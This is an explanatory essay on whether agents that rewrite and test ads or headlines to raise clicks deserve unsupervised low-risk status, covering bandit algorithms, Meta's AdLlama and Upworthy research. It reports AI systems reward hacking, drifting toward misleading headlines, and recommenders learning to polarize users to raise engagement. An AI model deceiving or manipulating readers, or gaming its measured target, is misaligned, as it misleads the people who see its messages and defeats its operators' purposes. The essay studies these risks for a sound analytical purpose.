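# Do self-optimizing persuasion loops deserve low-risk status for autonomous agents?

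## What is a self-optimizing persuasion loop, and what would low-risk status mean?

A self-optimizing persuasion loop is a system that repeatedly writes or picks messages, measures how an audience responds and changes the messages to increase that response. The messages may be advertisements, headlines, fundraising emails or political appeals. Marketers have long run such loops by hand. They write two versions of a message, show each to a randomly chosen group (an A/B test), keep the more effective one and write another to test against it. An autonomous agent, meaning software that acts towards a goal without a person directing each action, can now do all of that work. Some people would let agents do it unsupervised because no law seems to forbid it.

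A hypothetical company sells blackout curtains. Its website has an article about a trial in which adults who hung the curtains fell asleep nine minutes sooner, on average, than a comparison group. At 10 p.m. the owner gives an agent $300 and one instruction, to get as many people as possible to click through to the article, and goes to bed. The agent writes ten headlines and publishes each as an advertisement. After an hour, each has had 1,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of a message to one person). The best headline has 31 clicks, which gives it a click-through rate (CTR, or clicks divided by impressions) of 3.1%. The worst has a CTR of 0.9%. The agent drops the weak headlines, writes ten new ones modeled on the strongest, and publishes again. By 6 a.m. it has run eight rounds and published 80 headlines that nobody at the company has read.

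In this loop, the agent writes a headline, publishes it, measures the clicks, rewrites the headline and publishes again. A person could review any of these steps, but in the overnight case nobody does. The agent gets back one number for each headline, which doesn't show why people clicked or what they believed when they did. Clicks are a proxy metric, something easy to count that stands in for what the owner wants, presumably customers who buy curtains and don't return them.

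### Products that run the loop

Large companies already sell this. Amazon Ads, in *What is agentic AI?*, a guide for marketers, describes systems that launch campaigns, test variations and make changes without waiting for a person to approve every action. The guide divides the work into perception, reasoning, execution and adaptation, which is the same loop starting at the measuring step. People keep oversight of "critical decisions", a term Amazon leaves undefined. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026, Amazon Ads (2026) announced Responsive eCommerce Creative, which generates display ads and keeps adjusting them, including their message. Amazon promoted it with CTRs up to 37% higher and conversion rates (the share of people who go on to buy) 26% higher. These are the seller's own figures, and the 37% is a best case, but they show that Amazon expects its customers to care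 about clicks and purchases.

Adobe's *Autonomous marketing orchestration* (2026) is more explicit about the division of labour in its eight steps for building what it calls self-optimizing campaigns. The software experiments continuously, scales up the approaches that win and gives less weight to the rest. Marketers set the goals, the budget thresholds that trigger an alert, the brand-safety rules and the approval procedure for "sensitive actions or significant strategic shifts". Adobe insists that autonomous does not mean unsupervised, but under rules like these a reworded headline would probably be published without human review unless the marketer had listed wording as sensitive, because it is neither a budget overrun nor a shift in strategy. Adobe suggests tracking return on ad spend, conversion rate, customer acquisition cost and customer lifetime value. These metrics all measure what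 the business gets, and none would show that readers had come away with a false idea of the product.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wanted a system ready by the end of 2026 that would create and target ads, according to the business news site Verdict, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. A brand would upload a picture of a product and set a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the entire ad, with images, video and text, and choose whom to show it to.

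The second half of that plan is largely in place. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes Meta's suite of automated campaign settings. An advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of materials, and the system determines who sees which version, where, and at what price. The system treats most of what the advertiser specifies about the audience as a suggestion; in practice, the hard limits are location and minimum age. Excluding a single placement, such as Messenger, drops the entire campaign out of the fully automated category. By the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land, Meta offered end-to-end automation for sales, app and lead campaigns. Marketing Dive reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that revenue from such tools had passed an annual rate of $60 billion.

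Automation of ad writing has come more slowly. In June 2026 Meta presented a tool that examines a brand's past results, shows which ads perform and why, and uses those findings to generate new ones, with each round of testing informing the next. PPC Land (2026) reported that the tool was still in testing, with a wider release planned for the following months, and that Meta was also still testing a procedure for teams to approve changes to their ads. Advertisers would supply context and guidance and the platform would do the rest, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies* reported that Meta had also promised that its chat-based assistant for advertisers would take on campaign planning and creation during 2026. On October 6 the company said it was making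 the assistant more able to act as an agent and giving it a memory of what an advertiser had tried last quarter, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*. These steps fall short of a finished product that turns a picture and a budget into a running campaign.

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on October 21, Zuckerberg said the company had set up an evaluation to make Muse Wonder, its frontier model, better at autonomously improving the company's recommendation and advertising systems. The model works on the systems that pick ads for billions of people, rather than on a single campaign as the curtain seller's agent does.

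The curtain seller can already set up such a loop. In July 2026 Meta opened a connection that lets outside AI agents operate its advertising system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Levitan and Patel (2026) write in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that an agent can create, edit and delete ads, query impressions and click-through rate, and set up A/B tests. These tools cover publishing and measuring, and any capable language model can write and rewrite the ads. The account's owner sets rules for the agent. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with read-only access or required approval and widening the permissions "as confidence grows", but Meta offers no test for when confidence has grown enough. The owner therefore decides whether a person reads the headlines before they are published.

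Some of these loops only choose among existing options, while others write new ones, and this difference affects risk. Rijo notes that when Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022, the system tested up to 150 combinations of materials. A system that chooses in this way can use a bandit (an algorithm that shifts traffic towards the better-performing options while it is still learning which they are). If a person has read every option, the public will see nothing worse than what that person approved, apart from odd combinations. A loop that writes has no such limit. The curtain seller's agent might reach a headline in its eighth round that nobody would have included in the original options.

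### Four headlines for one article

Persuasion, the broadest term here, means trying to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most of it is harmless, and much is useful. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. Deception means causing a false belief, through either a false statement or a misleading true one. Clickbait is a headline that wins clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the content delivers. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend.

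None of these definitions mentions intent. Philosophers often require an intention to mislead for something to count as deception, which makes sense when judging people. But it is doubtful that a loop that only counts clicks intends anything, so requiring intent would rule out deception by definition, even though readers would end up with the same false beliefs whether or not the loop intended to mislead them.

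The curtain company's article gives the definitions something to work on. All four headlines below are invented.

| Type | Headline | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Blackout curtains helped adults fall asleep nine minutes sooner, trial finds | Persuasion |
| Vivid | Streetlight on your pillow? Blackout curtains got people to sleep nine minutes sooner | Persuasion |
| Withholding | They changed one thing in their bedrooms and fell asleep sooner. Can you guess what? | Clickbait, mild manipulation, possibly deception |
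| False | Doctors confirm it: blackout curtains cure insomnia | Deception, manipulation and clickbait |

The plain headline states the finding. Some readers will learn all they need from it and scroll on, which the click log records as a failure. The vivid headline appeals to a familiar annoyance, but it still includes the curtains and the nine minutes, so a reader can weigh them. An appeal to feeling is not manipulative in itself. If the headline were slightly stronger, such as "Your bedroom is wrecking your health", people would start to disagree about whether it was manipulative.

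Every word of the withholding headline is true. A rough test is to add the missing facts and see whether the headline still attracts readers. Here it mostly doesn't, which suggests that it attracted them by leaving information out. Teachers and novelists withhold things too, and this reader can find the missing facts in a few seconds, so "mild" seems the right word. Whether the headline also deceives depends on what people infer from it. If most of them expect to hear about an effect of half an hour, a true sentence has given them a false belief. The only way to find out is to ask them, and a loop that only counts clicks doesn't collect that information.

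The headline is easy to classify as false because the article mentions neither a cure nor insomnia, but it is harder to see whom it harms. At a click-through rate of 3%, 97 of every 100 impressions end without a click. Readers who click may learn from the article that the headline was wrong. The rest see only the headline, and anyone who believed it goes on believing it. The people most likely to stay deceived are therefore those who did not click, and the agent's data records nothing else about them.

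The term "dark pattern" applies to interfaces, so it doesn't cover a headline on its own. It becomes relevant if the agent may also edit the page the ad links to. Suppose the agent tries a pop-up with a large bright button that accepts both a discount and a monthly curtain-cleaning plan, and puts the option to refuse below it in pale grey type. If the agent chooses designs by counting sign-ups, it may well choose this one.

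### Risk tiers

An organisation would lose most of the benefit of agents if a person had to approve every action, so it sorts activities into risk tiers that set how much oversight each one gets. A company might let agents summarise documents without review, require a signature for payments above a set sum and bar agents from deleting customer records. Meta's account rules and Adobe's approval procedures are ways to enforce this kind of sorting. If an activity has low-risk status, the agent acts first and a person reviews the action later, if at all.

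The no-legal-risk tier is an informal category for activities an agent may run unreviewed because no law appears to forbid them. Unlike the tiers in statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, it isn't part of any official scheme. It is appealing because whether a law forbids an activity seems like a yes-or-no question that a lawyer can settle once, without anyone having to argue about ethics.

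The lawyer classifies the activity before the loop runs, working from the description "writes and tests headlines for an article on our website", which is lawful practically everywhere. The 80 headlines do not exist yet. If the insomnia claim turns up in round six, it is a medical claim about a product, which consumer law in many countries restricts. The activity then no longer belongs in its tier, but it is three in the morning and nobody is awake to reclassify it. The word "appears" is also ambiguous, because people may have noticed no prohibition either because there is none or because no one looked very hard.

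### Lawful, harmless, endorsed

The question "Is it safe to let this run?" combines three others. The first is whether the activity is lawful, which depends on the rules of a particular place. The second is whether it harms people. The third is whether the operator would approve of the system's actions if they saw them, which for the curtain seller means reading all 80 headlines.

The answer to the first question can be yes even if the answer to the second is no. Suppose the withholding headline takes 20 seconds from each reader who clicks and gives them nothing of value. No legislature would bother to ban that. But a million clicks would waste more than 5,500 hours, and a loop can reach a million clicks without anyone deciding that it should. Harms this small are hard to see in any single case, and legislators and courts mostly deal with cases where someone can point to an injury.

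The answer to the third question can be no even when the other two raise little concern. In June 2026, the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had automatically enrolled it in a tool that alters advertising images with AI. PPC Land reported that an ad with a distorted bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge. This was a failure whether or not it broke a law or injured a customer. A default setting caused it, rather than optimization for clicks, so it isn't evidence that loops drift. But it suggests how long an ad its owner never endorsed can stay up when nobody is checking.

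Conversely, an ad that lacks a legally required label may break the law without misleading anyone, if every reader can tell it is an ad. A dishonest seller might endorse the insomnia headline, but readers would be no better off. The term alignment failure therefore covers a system that pursues its measured target in ways that its operator *or the people affected* would not endorse.

There is still a decent argument for relying on the law. Advertising law in most countries already forbids deceptive claims. Courts and regulators have worked out the details over decades, and the rules are public, whereas people can argue about harm indefinitely. A finding that something is lawful is therefore some evidence that it is not badly harmful. That evidence is strong only if someone has checked the actual messages against the rules. Approval of a one-line description of a process that will later write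 its own messages is weak evidence. The four steps of the loop don't include a check of the messages, so someone would have to add one.

Even a perfect legal check would not answer the third question. Suppose the agent finds a headline that triples the CTR by attracting bored people who are not interested in curtains. They click, glance at the article for two seconds and leave. The agent logs its best night so far, but the owner has spent $300 and sold no curtains. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured target in a way that defeats its purpose. The headline breaks no law and does hardly any harm to the people who click on it.

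## How does a system that sees only clicks decide what to say?

The curtain seller's agent gets a click count for each headline and needs a rule for using those counts to choose what to publish next. Statisticians worked out the usual rules, the simplest of which is the A/B test, decades before language models could write advertisements.

### Testing two headlines

Suppose the company has two messages for its article, an honest one that 3.0% of viewers click and a misleading one that 3.6% click. The agent has to estimate these rates by showing each message to a random group.

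Luck easily hides a gap this small. A message with a true CTR of 3.0% will usually get anywhere from 20 to 40 clicks in 1,000 impressions, so a count of 36 could come from either message. An analyst who wants a reliable answer fixes the sample size in advance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of impressions per message, and p₁ and p₂ are the two CTRs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For CTRs of 3.0% and 3.6%, n is about 13,900, or 27,800 impressions in total. The overnight agent dropped headlines after 1,000 impressions each, so some of its winners probably won by chance.

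Checking the results too often makes this worse. *banditd* (2026), an ad-testing agent from a hackathon, simulated two messages with identical CTRs of 3% and checked the results 48 times, declaring a winner whenever the probability that one message was better passed 95%. This rule falsely named a winner in 44.5% of runs. A stricter rule cut that to 2.5% but lost more clicks when one message really was better. When the true CTRs were 3.0% and 3.6% and each message got half of 48,000 impressions, the stricter rule lost 109 clicks compared with showing the better message from the start, while the 95% rule lost 41. A seller who counts only clicks therefore has little reason to choose carefully between two similar ads. That calculation leaves out whatever readers lose if the ad chosen too early is the misleading one.

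### Thompson sampling

During an A/B test, half the audience sees the weaker message until the test ends, which loses about 83 clicks in the example. A bandit reduces this loss by moving traffic to the stronger message sooner. Each message it can choose is called an arm, after the levers of slot machines.

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, was devised in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. The basic version, described in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), needs only two numbers per arm, a and b, which can both start at 1. Each time someone sees the message, a goes up by 1 if they click and b goes up by 1 if they don't. The two numbers define a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), a curve showing how plausible each possible CTR is. Its average is a ÷ (a + b), and it gets narrower as impressions accumulate. To choose the next message, the algorithm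 draws one random value from each arm's curve and shows the message with the highest draw.

Suppose each message has had 1,000 impressions and performed exactly as expected. The honest one has 30 clicks, which gives Beta(31, 971), and the misleading one has 36, which gives Beta(37, 965). The two distributions overlap a good deal, but the value drawn for the misleading message is higher about 77% of the time, so it gets about 77% of the next impressions. If the click rates stayed the same through 5,000 impressions each, its share would be about 95%, without anyone having to declare a winner.

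Thompson sampling also keeps trying messages it has little data on. Russo and colleagues imagine two arms with long records, one succeeding 60% of the time and the other 40%, and a third arm with only a handful of trials and an estimated rate of 40%. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the best estimate, would probably never try the third arm again. Thompson sampling picks the first arm about 82% of the time, the second about 0% and the third about 18%, because the third might still be the best. This makes sense for slot machines, but every trial of a message shows it to a real person, so a false headline reaches some readers even if it loses.

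The *banditd* simulations include a case where two messages have CTRs of 3.0% and 3.6%. Compared with always showing the stronger message, Thompson sampling lost 15.5 clicks over 12,000 impressions, 26.8 over 48,000 and 38.7 over 200,000. Showing the weaker message loses an average of 0.006 clicks per impression, so the stronger message got about 78%, 91% and 97% of the traffic. An even split would have lost 36, 144 and 600 clicks.

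### Clicks that people regret

Suppose that everyone who clicks on the honest message is satisfied, while a third of those who click on the misleading one regret it, perhaps because they expected a cure. Per 10,000 impressions, the honest message gets 300 clicks and 300 satisfied readers. The misleading message gets 360 clicks, 20% more, but 120 of them end in regret, which leaves 240 satisfied readers, 20% fewer. The one-third is a guess, but the misleading message leaves fewer people satisfied whenever more than one in six of the people who click on it regret it.

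A better optimizer makes this worse. The table uses the same assumptions for 200,000 impressions, and its traffic share for Thompson sampling comes from the *banditd* simulation.

| How the traffic is divided | Clicks | Satisfied readers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message only | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Even split | 6,600 | 5,400 |
| Thompson sampling | about 7,160 | about 4,840 |
| Misleading message only | 7,200 | 4,800 |

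More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of the two CTRs more precise. The problem is that the operator chose to count every click as a success. If only clicks without regret counted, the misleading message would score 2.4% and the honest one 3.0%, and the same algorithm would move the traffic to the honest one. But the operator would first need some sign of regret, such as returned curtains.

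### Matching messages to readers

The algorithms described so far treat all readers alike. A contextual bandit also uses information about each reader, so it can show different people different messages. Li, Chu and colleagues developed one called LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page, then among the most visited pages on the internet.

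LinUCB describes a reader by a list of numbers, x. In the Yahoo test there were six of them. Five measured how closely the reader resembled each of five groups with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant. For each article the algorithm then computes a score:

score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first part of the score is the predicted CTR for this reader, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The weights, θ, come from a regression on the article's past clicks. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A summarises which kinds of readers have seen the article, so the bonus is large when few similar readers have seen it and shrinks as more do. The operator sets α, which controls how much the algorithm explores. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, records whether the reader clicks, and updates A and θ for that article.

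Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying logs from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random slice of its visitors. Whenever LinUCB picked the article a visitor had seen, they counted the event and any click, and they skipped all other events. Because the original choices were random, this gives a fair estimate of how the algorithm would have done live. Over a week of logs with about 36 million events, LinUCB's click-through rate was 12.5% higher than that of a simple bandit that ignored differences between readers. It even beat a policy that used hindsight to pick the most popular article overall.

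The paper discusses user satisfaction but defines the payoff as a click, the same substitution that causes trouble in the curtain example. The risk was smaller at Yahoo because human editors picked the pool of articles and refreshed it every hour.

If the pool includes a misleading message, personal targeting can do more harm than the average click rates suggest. Suppose that 40% of the curtain company's audience sleeps badly. The misleading message gets clicks from 5.4% of these people and 2.4% of everyone else, for an average of 3.6%. The honest message gets 3.0% from both groups. If a contextual bandit had a feature that tracked poor sleep, it would learn to show the misleading message to the bad sleepers and the honest one to the rest. The overall CTR would rise to almost 4.0%, higher than either message could reach alone. The false promise would go to the people with the most reason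 to want it to be true, and an owner who slept well might see only the honest ad.

### Choosing, rewriting and retraining

A persuasion loop can use feedback at three levels, and they differ in where a deceptive message can come from.

At the first level the system only chooses among fixed messages, as in every example so far. The click data can reveal that a deceptive message pays, but the message has to be in the pool already. (If a language model wrote the pool and nobody read it, the model's first draft supplied the deception and the clicks only promoted it.)

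At the second level, the system rewrites its messages using past results. The operator, or the agent itself, puts earlier headlines and their CTRs into a language model's prompt and asks for better ones. The model itself doesn't change, so without that record it would write as it did before. The curtain seller's agent works like this, and so does *banditd*, which writes four ads, uses a bandit algorithm to find the strongest and then generates four more from it. Its demonstration runs on simulated traffic, but once the owner has signed a spending limit, it buys credits for new images without further approval.

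A series of small edits can turn a true headline into a false one. An agent might begin with "Blackout curtains helped adults fall asleep nine minutes sooner", find that a version without the number gets more clicks, and switch to "fall asleep minutes sooner", which is vague but still true. If shorter versions keep winning, a later round might produce "Blackout curtains: asleep in minutes", which the trial doesn't support. No single edit looks like a decision to lie. Publishers' headline tests can help show whether real readers reward each step. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), from the research programme LASR Labs, gives some reason to take the general mechanism seriously. It reports that in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from feedback in its prompt, can make honest models reward hack, though it studies reward hacking in general rather than advertising.

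At the third level, the operator retrains the model on the response data. This changes the model's parameters, so it writes differently from then on, even for a new product and with no past results in the prompt. A tendency to exaggerate could spread from one campaign to every advertiser who uses the model.

A loop "discovers" a deception if feedback leads it to write a deceptive message that nobody supplied. Loops that rewrite messages or retrain the model can do this, unlike loops that only choose among supplied messages.

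### AdLlama, a language model trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta retrained on clicks and tested with real advertisers. In Meta's Text Generation tool, an advertiser types an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser picks which ones to run, up to five in total. Earlier models in the tool learned by imitating a curated set of rewritten ads.

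The team first needed to separate the effect of the words from everything else in an ad. Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts with the same image and targeting, so any difference in CTR between them came from the text or from chance. The team turned these tests into about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred. Every text had at least 2,000 impressions. At that minimum, a text with a true CTR of 3.6% would still, by chance, show a lower CTR than one with a true CTR of 3.0% about one time in seven.

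The pairs went into training a reward model, a second model that gives any ad text a score, r. Training adjusts the scores so that they fit this formula for the probability that text 1 beats text 2:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two ads with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring ad's chance to about 73%. On pairs it had not trained on, the finished reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. But even a small edge can matter over hundreds of thousands of ads.

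In the last step, AdLlama wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted AdLlama to raise the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β × KL − λ × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text and y is the rewrite. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far AdLlama's word probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. Without the length penalty, training pushed the model towards overlong ads. The weights β and λ set how much each penalty counts.

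Neither penalty depends on whether a claim is true. The KL term penalizes unusual wording, which probably rules out some wild claims, but "asleep in minutes" is ordinary advertising language and would be penalized little. Reward hacking appeared after a certain number of training steps, when the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. To deal with this, the team chose a version of the model using a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small round of human ratings. People easily notice repetitive text, but a fluent false claim would be harder to catch, particularly for a second reward model that had also learned from clicks.

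From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a range for this increase from just under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, a sign that they preferred its suggestions.

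The outcomes Jiang and colleagues report are clicks, impressions and the numbers of ads and variations. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. They don't report whether the ads were accurate, so the 6.7% could come from clearer writing, exaggeration or both. A later experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, did check for falsehoods, using language models as the audience.

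AdLlama also had safeguards that the curtain seller's agent lacks. An advertiser had to select each text before anyone else saw it. Advertisers know their own products and can remove an invented feature, although they may be less strict about a flattering half-truth. AdLlama was also trained in a single offline round on old data, so it was never trained on the results of its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding those results back repeatedly, so that the model could adapt to trends and try styles missing from the old data. If a company did that and also stopped having advertisers select the texts, it would have a persuasion loop that retrains itself.

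### When the audience can change

So far the readers have stayed the same while the messages changed. But messages also change readers, and some algorithms can profit from that.

Suppose a frightening message, such as "Your bedroom is wrecking your health", gets 20 clicks per 1,000 readers, while the honest one gets 30. Suppose the frightening message also leaves readers so worried about sleep that each later message gets 50. Over ten messages, sending only honest ones would get 300 clicks, while starting with the frightening one would get 470. A basic bandit would drop the frightening message because it assumes that click rates stay fixed and credits each message only with its own clicks, so any later increase would be credited to the later messages. Multi-step reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a whole sequence, often giving later ones somewhat less weight, so it can learn to send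 the frightening message first.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) showed an algorithm learning a strategy of this kind. A simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and a click counted as a success. The simulation had one built-in effect, loosely based on social media research, in which articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own. The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. After that, when they had become more partisan, it showed them left-wing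 articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their clicks.

A crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar numbers of clicks, so the polarizing strategy wasn't necessary. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, it kept learning that strategy.

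Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a myopic recommender, which looks only at the next response, with one that optimizes over a longer horizon. The long-horizon system got more engagement from simulated users, 7.49 against 5.71 on the paper's scale. The team also scored the same content by the tastes users had started with. The myopic system got 1.99 and the long-horizon one −0.08, so by their original standards its users had gained nothing. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 6.21 on the original tastes, though its engagement was lower, at 5.28. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement, which they say won't be true in every real setting. The experiments show that such systems can learn to shift users' preferences, but they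 don't measure how often deployed systems do so.

Short-sighted systems aren't entirely safe either. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less. Its objective didn't reward shifting tastes, but showing people what they were likely to choose shifted their tastes anyway.

A second layer of selection can also reintroduce long-term incentives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a learner an option that lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point on the next turn. Learners that counted only the immediate reward almost always refused, as intended. The team then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large groups often began to accept the trade, although each learner still counted only its immediate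 reward, because those that happened to accept had higher scores when the best were copied. In a toy news recommender, the same kind of selection made click predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

A business can add this layer without noticing. AdLlama's training scores one text at a time, so it doesn't reward preparing readers for the next ad, even though it uses reinforcement learning. The curtain seller's agent likewise judges each headline by its own clicks. But if the owner ran several agents for a month, kept the one with the most total clicks and copied its settings to the others, the selection would favour any agent whose early messages had made readers more likely to click on later ones. Reviewing messages one by one might not reveal this. The simulated recommender polarized left-wing users through the order in which it showed them articles,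 so every article could have been accurate.

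## Which messages win when real readers' clicks decide?

Upworthy, a US media site founded in 2012, ran the curtain seller's loop by hand for years. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for an article and pick the few most promising. Software showed each of those to a random share of visitors. The editors watched the click counts, stopped the test when they had seen enough and chose a headline to publish. If none did well, they rewrote the headlines and tested again.

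*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of every test Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. It covers 32,487 tests of 150,817 versions, each a headline with an image and sometimes a short text, with about 538 million impressions in total. It gives the wording, impressions and clicks for each version, but not how long readers stayed on the article or what they thought of it afterwards.

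Each Upworthy test was small. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports a median of about 3,100 impressions per version and a typical click-through rate of around 1.5%. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, a test of that size can reliably detect a rise from 1.4% to about 2.4%, but not a much smaller one. Many of the winners Upworthy published therefore probably won by chance. Researchers address this by pooling thousands of tests and looking for traits that the better headlines shared.

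Matias (2024) reported that assignment probably wasn't random in 22% of the archive's tests, those from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014. The likely cause was a web cache that served everybody one version until it expired and then served the next. Seven research teams that had published causal findings from the archive reran their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

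### Negative words

The best-known of those findings comes from Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. The journal accepted their analysis plan before they had access to the main data, so they couldn't fit the hypothesis to the result. Their filtering rules reduced 22,743 tests to 12,448, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard dictionary to count the negative words in each headline (most commonly "wrong", "bad" and "awful") and the positive ones ("love", "pretty", "beautiful"), then compared headlines written for the same article.

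In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so at the average CTR of 1.39%, one additional negative word raises clicks per 10,000 impressions from 139 to about 142.

The result has held up well, though mostly on the same data. According to *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), a university press release, two teams submitted papers on this question to the same journal in the same week, with almost identical results, and then merged them. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) analysed 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words helped. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen,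 Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines and found that the effects of negativity and language about group identity add together. This agreement makes an error of analysis unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that readers of other sites, a decade later, respond the same way.

To detect a 2.3% effect in one A/B test, the curtain seller's agent would need about 2.1 million impressions per headline. It has 1,000, so it can't learn from its overnight data that gloomy headlines get more clicks. A model like AdLlama, trained on millions of pairs of ads, could detect an effect this small and apply it for every advertiser who uses the model.

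"Negative" here refers to a count of negative words, so a negative headline isn't necessarily emotional or false. The main emotion behind the clicks was sadness rather than anger, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the work. A negative headline can also be more informative than its rival. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reprint, one headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, while the other asked anyone who supported the troops to give up 12 minutes. The first got a CTR of 0.92% and the second 0.21%. The winner was much darker, but it also gave readers a far better idea of the subject. By contrast, "Your bedroom is wrecking your health" is negative and goes well beyond anything the curtain trial showed. Counting negative words doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of headline.

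### How much to reveal

Upworthy was famous for headlines that left something out. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a paper on detecting clickbait in Spanish news, defines clickbait as deliberately omitting part of the information to make readers curious enough to click. The definition used here also covers exaggeration, but omission is the trait researchers have tested most.

Experiments conflict on whether headlines that withhold information do better than informative ones. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier results from lab and field experiments. Withholding headlines did significantly worse in three, significantly better in two, and showed no significant difference in four. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the experiments disagreed because they sorted headlines into two categories, when the effect depends on how much a headline reveals.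 Psychologists have found that people are most curious when they know something about a question but not the answer. They are less curious if they know too little to care about the question or so much that they have no reason to ask it.

To test this, they scored each headline's concreteness from 0 to 5 by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62, and the names of people, places and organisations automatically get 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgments of 176 people who rated whole headlines, so the scale is usable but rough. The analysis covered 8,977 tests in which the image stayed the same and only the headline varied.

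Vaguer headlines got more clicks when the headlines in a test were already fairly specific, as in the 51% of tests with an average concreteness score above 3.06. In the 9% with an average below 2.58, the more concrete headlines got more clicks. In the remaining 40% or so, concreteness made no reliable difference. Even at the extremes, the gaps were modest. Among the most concrete headlines, the model predicts a click-through rate of 1.17% for a vaguer version and 1.06% for a more concrete one. Among the vaguest, it predicts 0.86% for a vaguer version and 0.91% for a more concrete one.

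So a loop that counts clicks would tend to make a plain, specific headline vaguer, but only up to a point, because a headline that reveals almost nothing loses. For the curtain company, a headline that names the bedroom but hides the curtains might beat one that gives the full finding, while "This changes everything" would probably lose to both. That point may differ on other sites. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that Upworthy's visitors, who had come to a site known for withholding headlines, may have liked vagueness more than most people do. *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019) found that visitors to nine local newspaper sites preferred headlines that summarised the story.

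The concreteness score leaves out numbers, so it can't show whether headlines get more clicks when an edit removes "nine" from "nine minutes sooner", the first step in turning a true headline into a false one. Word count gives a partial answer. Longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy, so cutting words didn't by itself attract readers, at least on that site.

Withholding information doesn't have to mislead readers, either. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, participants chose whether to read or skip the chapters of an article. Some first saw how much of the chapter they already knew, according to a short test. Those who learned that they knew a third of it were more likely to read on than people who got no such information. The experimenters had described the gap in their knowledge accurately.

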